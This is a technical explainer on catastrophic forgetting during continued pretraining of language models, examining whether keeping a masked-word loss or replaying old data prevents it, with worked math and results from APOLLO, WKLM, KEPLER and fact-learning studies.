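# Catastrophic Forgetting in Continued Pretraining, and Whether Masked-Language-Model Replay Is Needed to Prevent It

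## Continued pretraining, masked-word prediction and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of what a neural network learned earlier when it learns something new. It matters for language models because developers usually train them more than once. They begin with pretraining on a very large body of general text, then often train the model further on other material, such as medical papers, another language, or sentences meant to improve its reasoning. This further training changes the same weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) that pretraining set, so the model may get worse at what it could do before. A common precaution is to continue training on the original objective alongside the new one. Researchers disagree about when that is necessary.

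### One model, three rounds of training

*APOLLO* (Sanyal, Xu and colleagues, 2022) further trained RoBERTa-Large, an already pretrained language model, to improve its logical reasoning. RoBERTa is an encoder, so its internal representation of each word draws on the words to both its left and its right. The model made three passes over 18.3 million Wikipedia sentences containing words such as "therefore" or "although", chosen on the theory that such sentences more often contain reasoning.

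That middle round is continued pretraining, the further training of an already pretrained model on large amounts of text before it is adapted to a particular task. The literature also calls it continual, adaptive or domain-adaptive pretraining. For fine-tuning, the last round, the team put a small new output layer on top of the model and trained it on labelled exam questions from two reading-comprehension tests, ReClor and LogiQA, with 4,638 and 7,376 training questions respectively. Continued pretraining typically uses millions of unlabelled sentences, while fine-tuning uses a few thousand labelled examples.

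### Masked words and next tokens

RoBERTa's original objective comes from BERT, an earlier encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built at Google. In masked language modelling (MLM) the training program hides some of the words in a text at random, and the model has to predict them from what remains on both sides. Take the sentence "The bridge was closed, so the bus took a longer route." With "bus" and "longer" hidden, the model outputs for each gap a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the mean negative log-probability of the words that really stood there:

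$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(w_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $w_i$ is the original word at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its gaps. If the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.5 and "longer" 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.5. If it gave both words a probability of 1, the loss would be 0.

BERT's pretraining chooses 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with a special mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In a passage of 200 tokens, that makes 30 to predict, of which about 24 are masked, 3 are replaced with random tokens and 3 are unchanged. Devlin and colleagues didn't mask all the chosen tokens because the mask symbol never occurs in fine-tuning, and they wanted to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning.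 The loss covers only the 30 chosen tokens, including the unchanged ones.

Models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen are decoders. They generate text from left to right, and their usual objective is next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token from those before it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in large language models, write the loss as

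$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. The two formulas have the same shape, an average of negative log-probabilities. What differs is the evidence available for each guess and the number of guesses. At "longer", a decoder has only "The bridge was closed, so the bus took a" to go on, while an encoder also has "route". And a decoder makes a prediction at every position, not at roughly one in seven.

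APOLLO's new objective was selective masking, a variant of MLM in which only certain kinds of words can be masked. Sanyal and colleagues chose verbs, adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions and particles, so in the example sentence "took" or "longer" could be masked, but "bridge" and "bus" could not. They added a second task, classifying each sentence as an entailment or a contradiction according to the type of keyword in it. *MERIt* (2022), an earlier method with the same aim, had kept the ordinary masked-word loss to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Sanyal and colleagues left it out, arguing that selective masking was close enough to it in format.

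### Forgetting in early networks

The worry behind that precaution predates language models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it had learned them all, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list and then another also forget some of the first, but gradually. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports the same rapid loss in networks that had to recognise items they had studied one after another. Ratcliff tried several modified networks, including one with prelearned memory, and none solved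 the problem.

The order of training made the difference, since the network learned the whole set when McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the sums together. Most later remedies that rely on old data build on this result. They keep mixing old examples in with the new ones, which limits how much training can worsen performance on the old examples while improving it on the new.

French also reports that McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, and that its later learning then showed no catastrophic interference, because new items from such a domain look much like old ones. RoBERTa is more like that network than like the 1989 network, which started untrained. The arithmetic figures show that a network can lose everything, but they don't estimate how much a large pretrained model loses.

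### What counts as having forgotten

Forgetting is a fall in performance on something the model could do before the new training, and it always needs a stated measure. If $m$ is a score on some test, then

$$\text{forgetting} = m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}$$

with the sign reversed when $m$ is a loss. The choice of $m$ can settle the answer in advance.

Even a plain accuracy score has this problem. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after the new training. Its net forgetting is zero, but it may have lost 80 of its old right answers and gained 80 others. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts losses only among the questions the model first got right, which here gives 80 out of 700, or 11%. Some of those 80 will be lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models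 at Scale* (2025) estimates how many from the error rates. By its formula, guessing alone would flip about 30 of the 1,000 answers from right to wrong, which leaves 50, or 5% of the test. One could therefore defend reporting 0%, 5% or 11% forgetting for the same pair of models.

For continued pretraining, a bigger choice is whether to measure forgetting with a direct probe or a fine-tuned score. A direct probe tests the model's outputs without further training. With RoBERTa, one could hide random words in ordinary text and compare the MLM loss before and after the continued pretraining, or have the model complete a sentence about a known fact. A fine-tuned score measures performance after the model is trained again on the test task itself, which can restore what seemed lost.

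The distinction goes back to the arithmetic networks. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment and saw the same collapse: of 16 old sums, the network still got 8.6 right on average after one pass through the new ones and 2.8 after five. They then resumed training on the old sums and added sums with three, which the network had never seen. Accuracy on the old sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. The network did about as well on the sums with three over those first five passes, so the rise alone is weak evidence that it had retained anything. Over 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the old sums than on the sums with three, while a fresh network trained on both sets showed no such difference. This is evidence that some of the earlier learning had survived.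 French adds that later work found cases where the loss was not shallow and recoverable in this way.

APOLLO's only test for forgetting was a set of fine-tuned scores. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned their model separately on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and it averaged 89.3, compared with 88.9 for the original RoBERTa. So the model remained at least as good a starting point for those tasks. The GLUE scores don't measure whether it had become worse at filling in missing nouns, which selective masking never hides. Such a loss may not matter much to a developer who plans to fine-tune the model anyway, but it would matter to one who wants to use its predictions directly.

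Direct probes can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating forgetting. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small decoders on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating sequences that used the deleted rules. Yet their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly intact, and when a deleted rule appeared in the context, the models could still use it to predict what followed. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. A model can therefore fail a direct probe long before it loses the information needed to answer it.

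*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) goes further and argues for separating forgetting from task success altogether, because a learner can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance. This seems right as a point about the concept of forgetting. But APOLLO's evidence, like McCloskey and Cohen's, consists of test scores, which can support claims only about performance on those tests.

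### Adding the old loss to the new

The standard way to guard against forgetting is to train on two losses at once:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old loss counts. At zero, the model trains on the new objective alone. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with $\lambda$ as high as 10 when the aim is to minimize forgetting. *Recall and Learn* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses a weighted average instead, $\lambda L_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{old}}$. This is the same objective apart from the overall scale, but $\lambda$ now multiplies the new loss, so a value of 0.8 here corresponds to 0.25 in the first form.

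Computing $L_{\text{old}}$ requires text, but as *Recall and Learn* points out, the original pretraining data is often inaccessible or too large to go through again. People have used several substitutes for it, and they tend to call all of them "replay".

In its simplest form, replay means mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new training and using the original objective on it, much like McCloskey and Cohen's mixed sums. The replay share is the fraction of training tokens or examples that comes from this original data. How large it has to be for current next-token models is a separate question.

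A developer can also keep the old objective but apply it to different text, usually the text already used in the new training. When the objective is masked-word prediction, this is a retained MLM loss. It continues to train the model to predict masked words, but it does not replay any particular document from the earlier training. If the text is unfamiliar, the model will also learn from it, which changes the weights further.

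Or one can leave the words of the text aside and train the model to match its own earlier outputs. The developer freezes a copy of the model before the new training begins. At each predicted position, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

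The sum runs over every entry $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the old model gave "longer" a probability of 60% and "different" 30% at the gap in "the bus took a ___ route". An ordinary prediction loss rewards any shift towards "longer", because that is the word in the text, but the matching loss penalises it. The matching loss starts at exactly zero because the two models are initially identical, and it affects the weights only once the new training has changed the model's predictions.

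Replay with the ordinary pretraining loss and replay with output matching can differ greatly in how much forgetting they prevent. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they substituted pretraining text from OLMo 3, an open model, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the ordinary next-token loss on the substitute text, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. With output matching on the same text, it forgot almost nothing. They suggest that the ordinary loss forced the model to learn a new distribution in addition to Verilog. This result may not carry over to encoders trained with masked-word prediction, particularly since the extra text in a method like APOLLO would be Wikipedia, which was already part of BERT's pretraining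 corpus. But it shows that training with the old objective can increase forgetting on some text.

### Three things that can change

Continued pretraining can change the objective, the text, and which weights are trained. APOLLO changed all three at once. Sanyal and colleagues trained only the top two of RoBERTa's 24 layers, on a filtered subset of Wikipedia, using selective masking and sentence classification. They attribute not needing an MLM loss to the similarity of the objectives. That may be correct, but the GLUE scores could also have stayed steady because the text was familiar, because the other 22 layers were frozen, or because the model was fine-tuned before each evaluation.

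So when developers must keep the old objective is a separate question from when they must keep the old data. A team that trains an encoder on legal contracts with ordinary MLM keeps the objective but drops the old data, while a team that trains a decoder to fill gaps in its original corpus keeps the data but changes the objective. Either model may forget, and a remedy that works for one may not work for the other.

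## Why training on something new raises the old loss

Nearly all language-model training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the current loss fastest. When the current loss doesn't include the old one, nothing prevents these steps from changing weights that the old task relies on. How much the old loss rises depends on its slope and curvature around the pretrained weights.

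### Slope and curvature

One step of training on the new loss is

$$w' = w - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(w)$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ lists the slope of the new loss with respect to each weight. If the step is small, the old loss changes by roughly its own slope times the movement:

$$L_{\text{old}}(w') - L_{\text{old}}(w) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(w) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}(w)$$

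The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. For example, if a model has two weights, with old slopes of 3 and 1 and new slopes of 1 and −2, the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the old loss falls by about 0.01. If the second new slope is −5 instead, the dot product is −2 and the old loss rises by about 0.02. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference, and build a training method that favours aligned gradients. The dot product is zero when two tasks use separate weights.

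This formula has little to offer for a model that has finished learning the old task. At a minimum of the old loss its gradient is zero, so the dot product is zero whatever the new objective is. Yet the old loss can only go up from there. The rise comes from curvature, which Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, write as

$$L_{\text{old}}(w+\Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{\max} \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

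Here $\Delta$ is the total movement of the weights, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Moving the weights twice as far in the same direction raises the old loss by four times as much. The two sides are equal for a single weight, but with millions of weights the bound is usually loose, because the movement is unlikely to line up with the direction of largest curvature. Frozen weights contribute zeros to $\Delta$, which is one way that freezing most layers could have protected APOLLO, although the remaining weights may then have to move further.

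Real models stop training somewhere near a minimum, so both terms can matter. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured them in small image classifiers, 20 steps into a new task. In networks that had learned the old task to at least 97% average accuracy, slope made up 10% to 35% of the combined effect. In a network that had reached only 78%, slope made up 57% when the tasks had separate outputs and forgetting was slow, and 23% when they shared outputs and forgetting was fast. For a language model, the importance of slope depends on whether more training on the old data would still lower the loss. Text is not fully predictable, so the loss never gets near zero, but it can still have a minimum.

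Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the curvature argument on small decoders, measuring forgetting by the loss on pretraining text. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, the curvature formula usually predicted a larger rise in this loss than they observed. The overestimate grew with the fine-tuning learning rate and the length of pretraining. The formula therefore gives only a rough upper bound on the rise, and a poor one when fine-tuning moves the weights far.

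Watts and colleagues also pretrained models with an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss. When such a model had learned the code as well as an ordinary model, its pretraining loss had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. They attribute the difference to lower curvature along the path of fine-tuning rather than to the weights moving less. In a model with a billion parameters, using this optimizer only late in pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics, but did not reduce it after training on a music dataset. A better pretrained model isn't necessarily a safer starting point. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that very long pretraining can make models more fragile. In its theoretical analysis, the damage is worst when the old and new tasks are misaligned.

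### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $x$, with old loss $2x^2$ and new loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$. Pretraining has left $x$ at 0, the minimum of the old loss. The slope of the old loss is zero there, so the slope formula predicts that the first step of training on the new loss won't raise the old one. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step moves $x$ to 0.1 and raises the old loss to 0.02, entirely because of curvature. At $x = 0.1$, the slope of the old loss is 0.4 and the slope of the new loss is −0.9. On the next step, the slope term adds 0.036 to the old loss and the curvature term adds 0.016, bringing the old loss to 0.072.

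If training continues on the new loss alone, $x$ ends at 1 and the old loss at 2. Adding the old loss with weight $\lambda$ moves the end point to $x = 1/(1+4\lambda)$:

| Training | Final $x$ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| New loss only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.48 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the model keeps most of its performance on the old task but does somewhat worse on the new one. At $\lambda = 10$ it forgets almost nothing but barely learns the new task.

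If the minimum of the new loss moves from 1 to 0.2, the new loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-0.2)^2$. Without replay, $x$ then ends at 0.2 and the old loss at only 0.08, which is 25 times smaller than before. The two versions of the new loss differ only in where their minima lie, and that determines whether leaving out the old loss is harmless.

A model with one weight has to trade the tasks off against each other, but a model with a second weight $y$, which the old loss ignores, may avoid this. Let the new loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2$, so that any pair adding up to 1 solves the new task. Starting from $x = y = 0$, gradient descent on the new loss alone moves both weights equally and stops at $x = y = 0.5$, where the old loss is 0.5. With any amount of replay, the combined minimum is at $x = 0$, $y = 1$, where both losses are zero. Replay then does not reduce final performance, because it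 only selects among solutions that are equally good at the new task. The replay solution is also further from the starting point, at a distance of 1 compared with 0.71 for the solution without replay. The distance the weights have moved is therefore a poor guide to forgetting unless the direction is also known.

### What counts as close

Selective masking and ordinary masked-word prediction can require different predictions for the same input, even though, as Sanyal and colleagues argued, their formats are similar. Suppose that in ordinary text the gap in "The problem was ___" holds "serious" 60% of the time, "solved" 20% and "money" 20%. Selective masking as APOLLO uses it never hides a noun, so when this gap comes up in training, the answer is "serious" 75% of the time and "solved" 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. A model that fits those figures perfectly gives "money" a probability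 of zero, so its old loss is infinite when "money" is the hidden word. Where grammar already rules out a noun, the two objectives require the same predictions.

This kind of conflict, where similar inputs require different outputs, is the worst case in the mathematical model in Hiratani's *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024). Dissimilar inputs with similar outputs are relatively benign in that model. Other work also finds that greater similarity doesn't always reduce forgetting. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) blended varying amounts of the first task's data into a dissimilar second task, and the networks forgot most at intermediate similarity. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reaches the same result in theory. A plausible explanation is that nearly identical tasks can share one solution, and very different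 tasks mostly use different weights, provided the network represents them differently, while tasks in between need different values for the same weights. An objective that keeps the old input format and output layer probably shares most of its weights with the old objective, so forgetting depends heavily on whether the required answers agree.

One can instead measure how close the new model is to the old one by comparing their outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) pretrained a small network on images of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different sets of outputs solved the task. A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence between the network's old and new outputs on the digits accounted for 96% of the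 variation in how much it forgot about the clothing. Three measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58%.

They then calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs and trained on those. This caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, which is stronger evidence than the correlation because they controlled the closeness themselves. In language models with about three billion parameters, the same kind of curve accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a similar study, reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and some cases where a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting. Output closeness seems to be a useful predictor of forgetting, but how well it predicts varies a lot with the setting.

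Predicting which particular texts a model will forget is harder still. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and recorded how much worse each one became at predicting about 140,000 documents from its pretraining data. For the one-billion-parameter model, neither textual similarity between task and document nor the dot product of their gradients had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1. The slope argument implies a stronger correlation for the dot product. Even at a minimum of the average loss, individual documents have slopes that cancel out only in the average, so the dot product should identify the documents whose loss rises. The correlation may be weak because the gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning.

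A much cruder rule did better. It multiplies a fixed fragility for each document by a fixed severity for each task, and it accounts for more than half of the variation in forgetting. The model largely forgot the same documents whatever it was learning. Similarity may still affect total forgetting, but one can't tell what a model will lose by looking for old text that resembles the new.

### A theory of how models lose facts

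The most detailed attempt to explain replay in language models comes from Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They reduce a fact to a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "studied at" and a university, and treat the object as a single token. Their model is a transformer (the architecture of all the language models discussed here) with one layer. For an input such as "Sam C. Mowdy's academic home was", it gives each possible answer $o$ the score

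$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{s} z_s\, y_{o,s}$$

where $s$ runs over the tokens of the input. The number $y_{o,s}$ is how strongly token $s$ supports answer $o$, and $z_s$ is how much attention the model pays to that token. A softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1, turns them into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues assume that the support values learn much faster than the attention weights, so they hold attention fixed while they analyse the rest of the model. The loss then has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. Each token's support values approach a target that depends on how often that token occurs with each answer in the training text, then fluctuate around it. The starting point affects only how long this takes. If the new text contains none of the old facts, the target contains none of them either, and with enough training the model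 forgets them completely.

Replay changes the target. If a share $\alpha$ of the training text is new, the frequencies of the answers that go with token $s$ become

$$p_s = (1-\alpha)\,p_s^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p_s^{\text{new}}$$

A small amount of replay can have a large effect partly because the target scores depend on the logarithms of frequencies. Cutting a frequency to a tenth lowers its logarithm by 2.3, whereas cutting it to zero sends the logarithm to minus infinity. Wang and colleagues add that replay enlarges the fluctuations around the target, which they think strengthens the memory of old facts.

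The main alternative they analyse is regularization, which uses no old text and instead penalises changes to important weights:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{k}{2}\sum_i \omega_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, the importance $\omega_i$ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to weight $i$. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a penalty changes the speed of forgetting but not its end point. They argue that the model keeps its old knowledge about a token only if all of that token's support values are important, which they consider unrealistic for a model that stores many facts.

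That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about importance. In the one-weight example, a penalty with $\omega = 4$ and $k = 0.5$ equals $x^2$, which is exactly what replay adds at $\lambda = 0.5$, so it also moves the end point to 1/3. Penalties can therefore change where training ends if they capture the curvature of the old loss and that curvature stays the same as the weights move. EWC is a rough approximation because it scores each weight separately, ignoring how weights act together. In Hiratani's model, a penalty based on the full sensitivity matrix considerably improved retention regardless of how similar the tasks were, while the weight-by-weight approximation was much less reliable.

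### Testing the theory on invented people

Wang and colleagues checked their predictions on biographies of 120,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. Invented facts ensure that the new text doesn't repeat the old ones by accident. They trained two small decoders, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 100,000 of the people and then on the remaining 20,000. The tests were direct probes, in which the model had to complete sentences from biographies that it had not seen in training. In every run below, Qwen got the first token of the answer right for at least 93% of the new facts. Its results on the old facts were:

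| Second round of training, Qwen | First token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before it | 95% | 83% |
| New biographies only | 25% | 5% |
| With EWC, three strengths | 13–23% | 1–4% |
| 10% replay, drawn from all old people | 94% | 78% |
| 10% replay, drawn from half of them | 83% | 60% |

With EWC, Qwen retained fewer old facts than with no protection, and at the strongest setting the share of new facts it could give in full fell from 65% to 10%. On Pythia, first-token accuracy on old facts was about 9% with or without EWC. Training stopped once the model reached a set accuracy on the new facts, so a penalty that slows learning can also prolong the training that causes the forgetting. These results are evidence against EWC as people commonly use it, and weaker evidence against protecting weights in general.

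Replaying one real biography from the first round for every nine new ones preserved nearly all of the old facts. Replaying text that the models generated themselves preserved fewer of them, and far fewer on Pythia.

In the last row of the table, half of the old people had no biographies in the replay data, yet the model still averaged 83% across all of them. Even if it scored 100% on the replayed half, it must have got the first token right for at least 66% of the facts about the others, compared with 25% without replay. So replaying some facts protected others. Shared name tokens may explain part of this, which would fit the theory. But the result also suggests that, without replay, the model lost access to some facts rather than losing the facts themselves, much as Luo and colleagues found with their artificial grammar.

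The theory covers only a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention, trained by plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't explain how several tokens combine into a higher-level concept, or why freezing the lower layers reduces forgetting. It also describes where training ends if it goes on long enough, but developers usually stop well before that. Marek and colleagues note that forgetting also depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates.

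Both rounds of training used next-token prediction, so only the text changed, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for the dispute about masked-word prediction. One can extend the frequency argument to selective masking, though these experiments didn't test this. If the masking never selected nouns, they would never be answers, so their scores would keep falling as long as training continued, even if every sentence came from the original corpus. Keeping an MLM loss on the same sentences would limit how far the scores could fall. The actual drop would depend on how long training lasts and how many weights it can change.

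## Experiments that remove the masked-word loss

The most direct test of whether a model still needs its original MLM loss is to run the same continued pretraining with and without it. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams did this with new objectives very different from masked-word prediction, such as detecting wrong names or doing arithmetic.

The two runs alone can't show how much a model has forgotten. That takes the starting model's score as well. If $S$ is the score on some test, the gap between the two runs has two parts:

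$$S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}} = (S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{start}}) + (S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{without}})$$

Only the second bracket measures what the model forgot when trained without MLM. The first measures how much it improved when trained with MLM. Suppose the starting model scores 80, and further training takes it to 84 with the MLM loss and 79 without. The gap is 5 points, but forgetting accounts for only 1 of them. The other 4 may come from the new objective or from more MLM training, which improves an encoder that hasn't finished learning. A fourth model, trained further on MLM alone, helps to separate these two explanations.

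### Detecting replaced names

Xiong, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Pretrained Encyclopedia*, trained all four models. Their method, WKLM, teaches an encoder facts about people, places and other named entities. A program replaces some of the names in a Wikipedia passage with others of the same type, which it looks up in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, it might change "The Danube flows through Vienna" to "The Danube flows through Lisbon". The sentence is still grammatical, so the model needs some knowledge of the world to detect the error.

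For each name, the model outputs the probability $P$ that it is the original one, based on its representations of the words just before and after the name. The loss is

$$L_{\text{replace}} = \begin{cases} -\log P & \text{if the name is original} \\ -\log (1-P) & \text{if it is a replacement} \end{cases}$$

If the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.22, and at 0.9 the loss is 2.30. The model sees the name and answers yes or no, whereas MLM requires it to choose a hidden word from its whole vocabulary.

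The team started with its own 12-layer version of BERT-base, which it had pretrained for two million updates on books and English Wikipedia. It then continued training for about a million updates on Wikipedia alone. Apart from the replaced names, the model had already been trained on this text, so any forgetting would come mainly from the change of objective. The full method kept an MLM loss but masked only 5% of the tokens, compared with BERT's 15%, and never masked tokens inside a name.

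All the tests below involve fine-tuning. In SQuAD, the model has to mark the answer to a question in a paragraph. TriviaQA and Quasar-T are sets of trivia questions, for which a search system supplies the paragraphs, and FIGER asks for the detailed type of a named entity. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Continued pretraining | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Quasar-T | FIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
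| None | 83.4 | 48.7 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| MLM only | 84.4 | 52.0 | 42.3 | 54.2 |
| Replaced names and MLM, 5% hidden | 84.3 | 52.2 | 43.7 | 60.2 |
| Replaced names and MLM, 15% hidden | 84.1 | 51.0 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Replaced names only | 80.5 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |

Removing the MLM loss lowers scores by about the same amount on SQuAD (3.8 points) and TriviaQA (4.0), but for different reasons. On SQuAD, the model trained without MLM scores 2.9 points below the starting model, so most of the gap is forgetting. On TriviaQA, it scores only 0.5 points below the starting model. Most of that gap comes from the improvement that the model trained with the MLM loss makes over the starting model, and MLM training alone gives nearly all of that improvement. On Quasar-T and FIGER, which depend heavily on knowledge of entities, the model trained without MLM beats the starting model by 1.8 and 3.9 points.

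Xiong and colleagues conclude that the MLM objective is essential for performance on later tasks. This is a fair summary if the aim is the best possible score, but only the SQuAD results give it good support as a claim about forgetting. Their BERT was also still improving under its original objective after two million updates, which makes any run that includes MLM look better.

Masking 15% of the tokens gave lower scores than masking 5% on all four tests, though only by 0.2 points on SQuAD. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the extra masking removed context the model needed to judge the names. If so, the MLM loss interfered with the new loss because both used the same masked input. A team that keeps an MLM loss therefore has to choose the masking rate as well as the loss's weight.

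WKLM also did well on a test without fine-tuning, in which a model ranks candidate answers to prompts such as "the capital of France is". It had a correct answer among its top ten 28.9% of the time on average, compared with 11.3% for BERT-base. But WKLM ranked the candidates with its new replacement detector, while BERT used its masked-word predictions. The result shows that WKLM learned its new task well, but the test didn't measure whether it could still predict masked words as well as before.

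### Fitting entities into a vector space

The largest loss came from an objective even further from MLM. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, trained RoBERTa-base on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two entities by a relation, such as Vienna, "capital of" and Austria. The encoder reads the opening section of the Wikipedia article on each entity and condenses it into one vector. Each relation has a vector too. Training moves the vectors so that, for a true fact, the first entity plus the relation lands near the second entity. The distance is

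$$d = \lVert h + r - t \rVert_1$$

where $h$, $r$ and $t$ are the three vectors and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. In two dimensions, if Vienna is at (1, 2) and "capital of" is (3, −1), their sum is (4, 1). If Austria is at (4, 3), the distance is 2.

For each true fact, the program makes a false one by replacing one of its entities at random. The loss is low when the true fact has a small distance and the false one a large distance:

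$$L_{\text{KE}} = -\log \sigma(\gamma - d_{\text{true}}) - \log \sigma(d_{\text{false}} - \gamma)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the margin $\gamma$ sets the boundary between near and far. This loss does not require the model to predict words. With $\gamma = 4$, the value the team used for language tasks, a true fact at distance 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one at distance 6 adds 2.13.

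The full method adds an MLM loss with equal weight, on 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books. Wang and colleagues kept it specifically to avoid catastrophic forgetting, and tested the choice on TACRED, where a fine-tuned model has to classify the relation between two entities in a sentence. They also ran two altered versions of the test, one that hides the names of the entities and one that shows nothing else. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds:

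| Continued pretraining | TACRED | Names hidden | Only names shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa-base) | 70.7 | – | – |
| MLM only | 70.2 | 54.0 | 46.8 |
| Knowledge graph and MLM | 72.0 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Knowledge graph only | 62.0 | 40.2 | 47.0 |

Without MLM, the model scored 8.7 points below the RoBERTa it started from and 4 points below the older BERT-base. Extra MLM training can't explain the gap, since on its own it slightly lowered the score. That makes KEPLER stronger evidence of forgetting than WKLM. However, the team chose the margin and the number of passes through the data by their effect on TACRED, then kept those settings when it removed MLM. A shorter run without MLM might have lowered the score less.

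In the altered tests, the model trained without MLM did about as well as the one trained on MLM alone when it had only the names to go on, but 13.8 points worse when it had to work out the relation from the rest of the sentence. It had kept what it associated with names but become much worse at using context. This is consistent with the objective, which scores only the summary vector for a whole description, not the representations of individual words.

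Another variant helps separate the effect of the old objective from that of the old data. It ran the MLM loss only on the 2.3 gigabytes of entity descriptions that the knowledge-graph objective already used. The model scored 70.7 on TACRED, the same as the original RoBERTa. That recovered 8.7 of the 10 points, and the wider text supplied the other 1.3, so keeping the objective mattered far more for TACRED than the breadth of the text. On MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, the variant scored 85.9, compared with 87.2 for the full method and 87.5 for RoBERTa. The descriptions come from Wikipedia, which RoBERTa had seen in pretraining, so the variant doesn't show what would happen on unfamiliar text.

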